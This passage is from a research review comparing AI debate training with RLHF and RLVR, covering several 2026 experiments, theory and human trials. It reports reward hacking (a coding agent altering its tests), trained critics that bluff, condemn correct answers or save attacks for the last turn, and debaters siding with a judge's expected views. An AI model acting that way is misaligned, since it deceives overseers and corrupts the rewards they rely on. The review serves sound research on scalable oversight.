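In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues say they would use debate chiefly to prevent mistakes in the reward across all kinds of task, rather than to train for honesty. Their example is a coding agent that earns a high reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. If training often rewards such behaviour, the model might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. They plan to extend debate to tasks that no program can check, possibly using a more powerful model's answers in place of the ground truth. Such a test would be closer to measuring ordinary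 truthfulness, but that model's errors would affect the results.

### Responses since publication

No independent replication appears to have come out by autumn 2026. Nobody outside Google could replicate the study exactly, because the dataset and the training algorithm are private. Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF. Their own results with language-model judges were mixed, which makes them wary of training without any human involvement.

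Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) raise a theoretical challenge in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They point out that the usual proofs assume the players already know how the judge will rule, whereas players in training have to discover it. In their model, a proposer answers a series of yes-or-no questions, a debate follows each answer, and the players see only the judge's verdict. They measure success by how many wrong answers the proposer gives.

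They construct cases in which players who try to defeat each other never learn to answer correctly, while players who cooperate to draw out the judge's considered view make only a fixed number of mistakes. They also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. For any number d above 1, there are problems that a learner could master with d mistakes under a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts raise the total to at least on the order of d × k. With d = 20 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is roughly 2,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary online learning of similar difficulty, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from 100 errors, the total would be under 200.

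These are worst cases, and the results do not show how common they are. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge made many errors and the players were opponents, yet the proposer improved and kept its gains. The theorems do identify a risk in applying the same method to new subjects, where a judge's occasional errors could teach the policy disproportionately many falsehoods. Cooperation would be difficult to arrange, because it requires two players that both help the judge reach the right answer. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to behave that way, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

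## Other trials, and which part of debate does the work

Compared with a judge's verdict on an answer alone, debate training adds a critique, practice for the critic and sometimes a rebuttal. Each addition takes more computation, and practice can also teach the critic to mislead. Four smaller studies from 2026 help show which of these parts produces the gain. Two trained debaters, one used selection instead of training, and one only measured verdicts.

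### Better answers, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained one model as both proposer and critic on mathematics. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Wells and colleagues used the harder problems in MATH, a public set of competition questions. In a two-turn version, the judge ruled after a proposal and a critique. A four-turn version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a closing speech from the critic.

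Proposer accuracy on new problems rose under every method. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate ended with accuracy between that of the single-player baseline and RLVR. When Qwen itself was the judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. Qwen could already classify nearly every solution correctly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

The Llama judge's verdicts got worse while the proposer improved. In the four-turn version, judge accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution strongly, for example by complaining that it wasn't a complete proof. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics worked on the Qwen judge, but more slowly. The proposer could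 keep improving because correct answers only had to win more often than wrong ones.

Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn, several times the word limit that restrained DeepMind's critic, and always had the critic speak last.

The accuracy curves come from a single random seed, so the methods' ranking could be partly luck. Wells and colleagues also put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts, and they present the experiment as an illustration. No larger follow-up appears to have come out by October 2026. The baseline was still improving when training stopped, so the experiment can't show whether a critic would have prevented the later decline DeepMind saw.

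Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen already scored close to the maximum on MATH, which they think is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to solve familiar problems in fewer tokens.

### A demanding protocol and a very small model

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained players for prover–estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into sub-claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and debated answers to QuALITY's questions about long stories. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided which sub-claims were true.

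The estimator was trained to minimise its Brier score, (y − p)², where p is its stated probability and y is 1 for a true sub-claim and 0 for a false one. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always says 50% scores 0.25. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator was updated every round and the prover every fifth round, so the prover had at most about 20 updates.

Neither player clearly learned anything. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its divergence from the starting model barely changed. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In one debate by the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly all of them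 a probability close to 50%, even though it had access to the story.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural: incentives that favour honesty in theory do not produce a strategy that this kind of training can learn. Their evidence is too weak to support this. They write that the players settled into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover's behaviour barely changed, so it had not learned to exploit anything. The limitations they list include small models, little computing power, shallow debates and no direct training in writing good sub-claims.

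The theory also assumes that an honest prover can find a sound argument and answer each part of it, which these models could not do. The experiment does show that a guarantee about the best strategy doesn't help players who are too weak to find that strategy. Guan and Hou sensibly propose to check the reliability of the truth labels first, then train the estimator on a curated set of sub-claims, and then train the two players together.

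### When a critique improves the verdict

Without training any models, Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critique helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. They used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Their main baseline was consultancy, but the proposer chose its own answer, and in debate the critic could agree with it.

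| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Judge checks for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
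| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of summarising what the players said.

The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy and about as well as before in debate, which cut the gain to 7.3 points. The team did not rerun the puzzles with those instructions.

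Macro-F1 also depends on how often a judge says yes, so a judge could score higher just by becoming more willing to reject answers. The team later reported smaller gains from debate in plain accuracy, of 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair. Averaging the judge's accuracy on correct answers with its accuracy on wrong ones gives gains of 13 to 14 points. The gap between the judge's acceptance rates for true and false answers, T − F, changes by twice as much, so the critic widened it by about 26 to 29 points.

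Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with a condition they call a *usable advantage*, which has two parts:

- The critic must be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than a judge who sees only the answer.
- The judge must treat the critic's speech as a set of claims to check.

Debate can fail even when the debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them, as all five debaters were. In the two pairings where it failed, the judge could already classify answers about as well as the critic. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair. Those judges also checked less for themselves once the critic had responded.

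Both parts of the condition held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either part matters without the other. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable, and five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the condition from that of general ability. The condition is still useful to test before training. Using a few hundred questions with known answers, a developer could measure whether the critic classifies better than the judge, and read the verdicts to see whether the judge checks.

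The judge may also have been copying the critic. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's. The team later found that judges did much worse on questions where the critic was wrong, though those questions were probably harder too. If a judge mostly adopts the critic's verdict, it benefits because the critic is a better classifier. A critic trained with a constant-sum reward can't provide that benefit because it learns to object to everything, so only the content of its objections, not the fact that it objects, can help the judge.

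### Selection in place of training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, tested how a proposer's accuracy changes as the pressure to win increases. To avoid paying for reinforcement learning, it used best-of-N selection on 28 questions. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of every answer and 20 rebuttals to every critique. Each question therefore required more than 52,000 pieces of text and cost about $500. In the main experiment, an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange with a single word, "yes" or "no". The score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

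With this much text on file, the group could calculate the effect of selection without generating more. If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom of the 50, the chance that it wins a best-of-n selection is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

With n = 1, every answer has a 2% chance of being selected. The top answer's chance rises to 18% with n = 10 and 33% with n = 20. The critic favours the critiques that lower the judge's score the most. Each answer's value is its expected score after the critic's selection, and the proposer selects among answers by that value. Proposer accuracy is the probability that the selected answer is correct.

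The questions were programming problems, grid puzzles from the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. The group chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right, to leave room for improvement.

On the ten programming problems, selection without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, a sign of reward hacking. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. The critic also reduced overfitting to the judge on the Lean proofs. On the grid puzzles, selection without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points, so there was no overfitting for a critic to reduce.

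Arcadia Alignment also tested whether debate's advantage came only from extra thinking, by giving the proposer as many additional thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs.

Making the critic stronger, by having it select from ten critiques instead of using a typical one, did not measurably change accuracy on any of the three tasks. The experiment had so few questions that it could have missed a small effect, and the group calls the result inconclusive. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was more likely to find an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critic found no such input, and selecting for persuasive critiques reduced accuracy.

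One of the five shows how fragile this help can be. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on N arms of length M, starting from the centre. It used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1). A weak critique miscalculated a small case and left the judge's score at 0.59. A stronger critique tried two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the true answer was 4, after which the judge's score fell to zero.

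The judge correctly ruled that the program was wrong, but did so by accepting the critic's false calculation. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one tip and getting from there to the other tip takes 4 more steps on average.

### Whether one critique is enough

The studies that got useful results compare as follows:

| Study | One critique against none | A stronger or trained critic | Rebuttals |
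|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Slightly higher and much steadier accuracy | Frozen critics did no better than no critic | Helped only a weakened judge |
| Wells and colleagues | Higher accuracy with a weak judge | Not tested | Not tested separately |
| Elasky and colleagues | Better verdicts in three of five pairings | Not tested | No difference |
| Arcadia Alignment | Less overfitting on programming and proofs | No measurable difference | Helped on two tasks, hurt on proofs |

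In all four, most of the benefit came with the first critique. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairings where debate worked, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not it read the later speeches. They suggest a shorter procedure for scoring answers, in which a critic checks each answer once and the judge then rules.

The critique has to be independent of the answer's author, and a second advocate was not an adequate substitute for it. When the team replaced the critic with a second consultant, who wrote and defended its own answer, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance, and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

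Comparing debate with consultancy can also overstate debate's benefit, because a one-sided defence can mislead a judge more than no defence at all. A judge that sees only the answer is closer to the single-player baseline in training. In the three successful pairings, debate also outscored that judge, by 15 to 19 points of macro-F1. But when the team later added mathematics problems, debate between gpt-oss models scored 0.746, against 0.682 for consultancy and 0.750 for the answer alone. On those problems, the critic only offset the harm done by the proposer's defence.

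"One critique" also means something different in the selection experiment. When Arcadia Alignment left the critic unoptimised, it averaged the judge's score over all 50 critiques of an answer. A follow-up analysis found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique had very little except on programming problems with rebuttals.

Suppose a critic finds the flaw in a wrong answer 30% of the time. A single critique will usually miss the flaw, and the wrong answer may then outscore a correct one that happened to draw a misleading objection. If the wrong answer's score is averaged over 50 critiques, it reliably reflects the 30% detection rate. DeepMind's training runs sampled one critique per attempt and averaged eight of the judge's verdicts on it, which reduces the variation from the judge but not from the critic. Sampling several critiques per answer might make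 the reward more reliable, but it would take more compute.

### Whether the critic has to learn

The null result on stronger critics seems to conflict with DeepMind's frozen-critic runs, which led Kenton and colleagues to conclude that the critic must train alongside the proposer. *RLAC* (Wu, 2026) also reports that a critic that keeps learning works better than a fixed one in both factual writing and programming.

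The most likely explanation is that selecting among finished answers differs from learning to write them. In the selection experiment, Sonnet wrote its 50 answers before any critic replied, and nothing it wrote for one question affected the next. A policy in reinforcement learning faces the same frozen critic repeatedly, so it can learn what that critic overlooks, just as it can with a fixed judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that work across many questions, and Kenton and colleagues suspect their baseline policy learned tricks of this kind.

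Long training can also apply more pressure than best-of-20 selection. Selection can only choose among answers the model already gives, while long training can make once-rare answers common. Some accuracy curves in the selection experiment were starting to bend downwards even with a critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic might become useful only after the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary critic.

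The critics' instructions may also matter. The selection experiment's prompts forbade the critic to concede, so it attacked every answer from the start. DeepMind's standard prompt allowed concessions, and a frozen critic with that prompt might have kept conceding and left wrong answers unchallenged. Kenton and colleagues mention the frozen-critic runs only briefly, so it is unclear which instructions those critics had.

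A stronger judge is a less convincing explanation. DeepMind's judge was more capable than the selection experiment's, which answered in one word, so a frozen critic may have been little help to it. But when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about the programming problems, this mainly raised the judge's accuracy without a critic and did not change Arcadia's conclusions about the critic.

The two findings can therefore both be right, because an ordinary critic may be enough under light pressure but fail under long training. Two long training runs, identical except that a competent critic is frozen in one and learns in the other, would settle the question if each were repeated with several seeds. Wells and colleagues also wanted a fixed-critic comparison but had not run one.

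Training a critic to win also teaches it to bluff, and this comparison would have to include that drawback. Wu avoids much of the problem with a different reward. The critic points out a likely error, such as a false statement or an input the program can't handle, and an outside check determines whether the error is real, so bluffing earns no reward. But someone has to supply the check. That makes the method closer to RLVR than to a debate decided by a judge's opinion, and the result supports training a critic only where its objections can be tested.

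### What rebuttals add

A rebuttal can help the judge only if the critique was misleading, and the studies differ in how often it was. The untrained critic in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues mostly erred by failing to object, so the proposer had few false objections to rebut.

In the selection experiment, the critic had to attack correct answers as well as wrong ones. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles. A rebuttal also helped DeepMind's weakened judge, which a bluffing critic easily misled. In these cases the rebuttal seems to have undone some of the critic's damage.

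On the Lean proofs, a rebuttal raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the proposer was persuading the judge to accept proofs that didn't work. A judge can settle a dispute about a short program by tracing it on a small input. Predicting whether Lean will accept a particular line of a proof is harder, and the judge could not run the proof to find out, so a confident defence may have been as hard to check as the proof itself.

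The order of speeches also matters. In Wells and colleagues' four-turn debates, the critic learned to save its main attack for the closing speech, so the rebuttal could not answer it.

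## Which kinds of question favour each method

Most of the debate experiments used mathematics, programs, puzzles or stories, but people ask language models about almost anything. No experiment has compared RLHF with debate training across kinds of question, so the comparisons below are predictions. They depend mainly on how much a rater can find out without help and whether a critic has anything true to add.

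### Facts that raters can look up

RLHF should make answers about as truthful as debate would, with fewer resources, if raters look up the facts. A rater who has found a country's capital in an encyclopedia gains nothing from hearing two models argue about it, and one of the models could persuade the rater to reject the right answer. In the trials by Parrish and colleagues, judges could search the story, and they were no more accurate with arguments than with well-chosen quotations alone.

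Raters in a hurry may not check answers, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often scored answers that agreed with a user's mistake above answers that corrected it. A critic could point out such mistakes, but giving raters sources and enough time would be simpler. If the correct answer is on record, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) without a rater or a critic.

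### Documents and code too long to read

Debate should have a clear advantage over RLHF when a rater has no time to read the whole source but can check a quotation from it. Suppose a model summarises a 300-page safety report and wrongly says that the report records no interaction between drugs A and B. A rater with five minutes can judge little more than whether the summary is clear. In a debate, a critic that has processed the whole report can quote the line on page 212 that records an interaction, and the judge can check that line in seconds. The experiments that hid a story from the judge support this, although they assigned each debater an answer to defend.

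A false summary is harder to expose when no single quotation refutes it. One quotation is enough to refute the claim that the report records no interaction. But if the claim is that its evidence suggests a low risk overall, each player can quote the pages that suit its case, and the judge can't tell which pages are typical.

With code, the equivalent of a quotation is an input that makes the program fail. The judge should be able to run the critic's example, because a judge who can't may believe a false report of a failure, as happened in Arcadia Alignment's experiment. RLHF has a known weakness with code, since the training by Wen and colleagues made people accept faulty programs more often. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents and of coding agents' work among the tasks that most need debate, though they trained only on mathematics.

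### Reasoning that splits into checkable steps

If a program can check the final answer, RLVR should beat both methods, as it did in the DeepMind experiment. Debate is more useful when a person can check each step but no program can check the conclusion, as in an engineering estimate or a legal argument.

The critic helps mainly by telling the judge which step to check. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a sound step one time in ten. If she checks every step of a ten-step argument and rejects the argument whenever a step seems wrong, she will reject 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of sound arguments. If a critic has to name one step and she checks only that one, she will reject 10% of them. She will also catch most unsound arguments, provided the critic names the faulty step.

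Theoretical work on debate usually leaves out the mistakes a person makes when checking a claim, because it treats the judge as an efficient algorithm. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives guarantees for a human checker that depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Developers would have to measure both rates for each kind of task.

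RLHF raters could also check steps one by one, but they usually only choose the better answer. The judge in the DeepMind experiment also ruled only on the final answer, so the experiment did not test the benefit of settling a single step. Debate would lose this advantage if the critic knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't find the error, as happens with obfuscated arguments.

### Facts that neither player knows

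Neither method is likely to help much if the policy has never learned the relevant fact. When one model plays both proposer and critic in a debate, the critic has the same gaps in knowledge as the proposer. If the model has wrongly learned that drugs A and B are safe together, it will say so as proposer and have no reason to doubt that answer as critic. It will still object, because it is rewarded for objecting, but its objection will be no stronger than one it would make to a true answer.

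Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that one premise of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, gives no protection against honest error. A lie requires the speaker to believe that the claim is false, so a debater that sincerely believes a falsehood is not lying and can defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth.

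When the model doesn't know a fact, any correction in a debate has to come from the judge. RLHF may have a small advantage if some raters know the fact, because their choices shape the reward without a critic trying to change their minds. If no rater knows it either, the best answer is to admit uncertainty. Debate could encourage that if its rules required the proposer to give a source for each claim, which would make guesses easy to attack, but this idea needs testing.

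A critic with different training, or with access to a search engine, might know what the proposer doesn't. The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. Panels of seven model judges read a debate and then discussed the question. In panels that mixed several models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be chance. The mixed panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from the models alone.

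### Contested claims and questions of value

Debate looks promising for questions that have a correct answer but that people disagree about, such as how well a type of mask filters the air. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested it on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics.

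Each person first judged a claim true or false. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single AI consultant, which was assigned the correct side half the time. The models had reference sources to cite. After three rounds, the person judged the claim again. The team analysed 448 sessions of each kind, and each session lasted about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy |
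|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for judges with mainstream views. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2). Much of debate's advantage came from keeping judges who started out right from changing their minds. When a consultant argued against a correct first judgement, about half of the judges abandoned it.

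In the paper's breakdown, judges sided with the consultant about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a gap of 21 points. In debate, the correct side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a gap of 40 points. A reward based on these verdicts would therefore favour the truth about twice as strongly in debate as with a consultant, at least until the policy learned to exploit the judges.

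Debate also improved the judges' calibration, though only to a modest level. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Judges were so overconfident after consultancy that they would have scored better by always claiming 50% confidence, which gives 0.25.

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested little-known topics rather than public controversies, and each person saw only one debate. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Accuracy rose significantly after debate but not after consultancy. Judging from the percentages, though, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final accuracies could be chance.

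Some people in that study read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Accuracy improved more when the researchers grouped individual judges and weighted their votes by confidence, rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. A developer could use these combined votes as the reward, though each would need several people.

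Model judges are a less certain substitute for people on contested topics. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 69.8% without a persona. In the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4 judges instructed to hold a mistaken belief were right 13.1% of the time before a debate and 8.1% afterwards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges were also told to revise the belief if the argument was strong enough, so these results partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

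Other disagreements are about values, so experts can't supply a correct answer. Carro and colleagues (2025) used 145 such questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They first recorded each of four models' positions, then described a judge likely to hold the opposite view and asked the model to choose a side to argue. In one case, the model's initial answer put duty above retribution, and the judge was described as vindictive and drawn to vigilante justice.

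The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely did so when they had no description of the judge. Having an opponent did not reliably prevent switching, since two models switched more often in debate than in consultancy and the other two did the opposite. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and usually picked the same side of a dilemma whichever models argued it. If models could learn a judge's opinions during training, debate might therefore reward agreement with the judge, just as RLHF can reward agreement with the rater.

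Neither method can make a moral judgement more truthful in the sense of matching a ground truth. RLHF is the more direct way to reflect a chosen group's preferences. Debate may still help with factual questions within a moral argument, such as whether a punishment deters crime.

### Better labels without training debaters

Debates between untrained models can also improve the labels used in other training. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, in the hope that the student will outperform its teacher. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang and colleagues used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to supervise one with 14 billion. They worked with up to 20,000 examples from each of four datasets:

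1. Two copies of the large model argue for three turns over whether an answer is correct.
2. On half of the examples, the small model learns from the answer key to classify answers as right or wrong, with the debate transcript attached. Four copies of the small model do this, each with transcripts from a different set of debates.
3. The four copies classify the other half, and their average prediction becomes the label.
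4. The large model learns from those labels.

| Training of the classifier | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | CosmosQA (common sense) | AnthropicHH (human preferences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, answer key | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Large model, ordinary labels from small model | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Large model, debate-assisted labels | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
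| Large model, answer key | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |

On the first three datasets, debate-assisted labels closed 56.5% to 76.5% of the gap between the small model and the large model trained on the answer key, compared with 30.4% to 51.3% for ordinary labels. The gaps were narrow, so the gain from debate was only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The preference results provide little evidence, because even the model trained on the answer key did barely better than guessing.

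Most of the gain came from combining several debates. With one small model and one set of transcripts, the large model's accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than with ordinary labels. Four small models that shared the same transcripts did about as well as one. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, averaging the judge's score over many critiques also made a large difference.

A developer could use such labels to fit a reward model for RLHF. The debaters would get no practice at fooling the judge, which avoids one of the main problems with debate training. But the small model still needs an answer key for some questions of the same kind. The large model also learned only to classify a fixed set of answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels would remain reliable against a policy trained to exploit them.

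### From mathematics to ordinary conversation

Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the answer. This could happen if developers ran debate training directly on such questions, or if a policy trained on mathematics became more truthful about other subjects. The DeepMind experiment did not test either possibility.

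The human trials are relevant to direct training because they show that debate can improve verdicts on medical and scientific claims. However, no model in those trials was learning to exploit the verdicts. Wu's critic did work on factual writing, but an outside check confirmed its objections, and such checks are rarely available in ordinary conversation.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) explains that rewards for open-ended tasks are hard to choose because human preferences are expensive to collect, model judgements are biased, and answer keys cover few subjects. Its alternative, SpyRL, is a game in which the players have different information and one is secretly a spy. A program has a record of who the spy is, so it can calculate the reward without judging anyone's answer. Players are meant to need skill at the underlying task to do well, but identifying the spy is different from giving a true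 answer, so the game would need a separate test of truthfulness.

The other obstacle is that training the critic also changes the shared model. Users never see the critiques from training, but the updates remain in the weights. In the DeepMind runs, those updates taught the critic to attack correct solutions and, against the weakened judge, to bluff.

Those runs are somewhat reassuring, because the same model could produce misleading critiques as critic and still solve problems correctly as proposer. It evidently learned to behave differently under each role's prompt. But asking a model to review an essay or a diagnosis is much like asking for a critique, so a model trained this way might invent faults in good work even if its own answers stayed accurate.

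Kenton and colleagues leave effects on deception, sycophancy and persuasion to future work. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who observed that learning to exploit a reward can make a model misbehave more widely. A direct test would be to have the model review correct work before and after debate training and count the errors it invents. The MASK benchmark could show whether the model had also become more likely to lie under pressure.

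Rewarding the critic for the quality of its arguments could encourage insincerity more than rewarding it for winning the verdict. In the 2025 experiment, models won more debates when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

### What each method costs

RLHF needs many human labels at the start. If people judged one debate for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparisons, at 11 minutes per debate as in the COVID-19 study, the judging would take about 6,050 hours. Judges who only read a transcript would probably be faster than judges who questioned the debaters.

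Elasky and colleagues note that human labels are often expensive and collected in advance, while machine labels can be brittle. Labels collected in advance don't cover the new kinds of answer a policy learns to write during training, but a model judge can assess those answers as they appear.

The table counts model calls for each answer that contributes to an update. The RLHF figure is based on one call to write the answer and one to score it. The other figures follow the DeepMind set-up, with eight verdicts per attempt. Debate needs 10 calls to train on an answer. Roughly half of the batch goes to each role, so there is about one critique per answer, and training on it adds about 9 calls. The debate count excludes the fixed answers that the critiques respond to.

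| | RLHF | Model judge, no critic | Debate with a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Tens of thousands of comparisons | None during training | None during training, but people should audit the verdicts |
| Model calls per trained answer | 2 | 9 | About 19 |
| Main difficulty in training | The policy exploits the reward model | The policy exploits the judge | The critic exploits the judge unless the rules restrict it |

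Debate calls also take more compute, because the judge has to read the critique as well as the answer. The labelling method by Lang and colleagues needs 12 debate turns per example, but these are run only once, before the large model's training begins.

RLHF is easier to run because only one player learns. DeepMind's debate training needed a lower learning rate, a word limit on critiques, more training steps and more complicated software, but its accuracy lasted much longer.

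### Comparison by kind of question

| Kind of question | Method likely to give more truthful answers | Why | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts raters can look up | RLHF, or little difference | Raters can settle the question without a critic | Arguments didn't help judges who could search the story |
| Long documents or code | Debate | A critic can point to the decisive line or a failing input | Debate helped judges who couldn't see the story; results on code are mixed |
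| Reasoning in checkable steps | Debate, or RLVR if a program can check the answer | The judge can concentrate on one disputed step | Kenton and colleagues found slightly higher and much steadier accuracy in mathematics |
| Facts neither player knows | Neither | The critic has the same gaps as the proposer | Mainly the argument about sincere belief by Carro and colleagues (2025) |
| Contested factual claims | Debate | Judges hear the case against their first opinion | Human verdicts improved in the studies by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues (2026) |
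| Questions of value | Neither, though RLHF reflects preferences more directly | There is no agreed ground truth | Models chose the side they expected the judge to favour |
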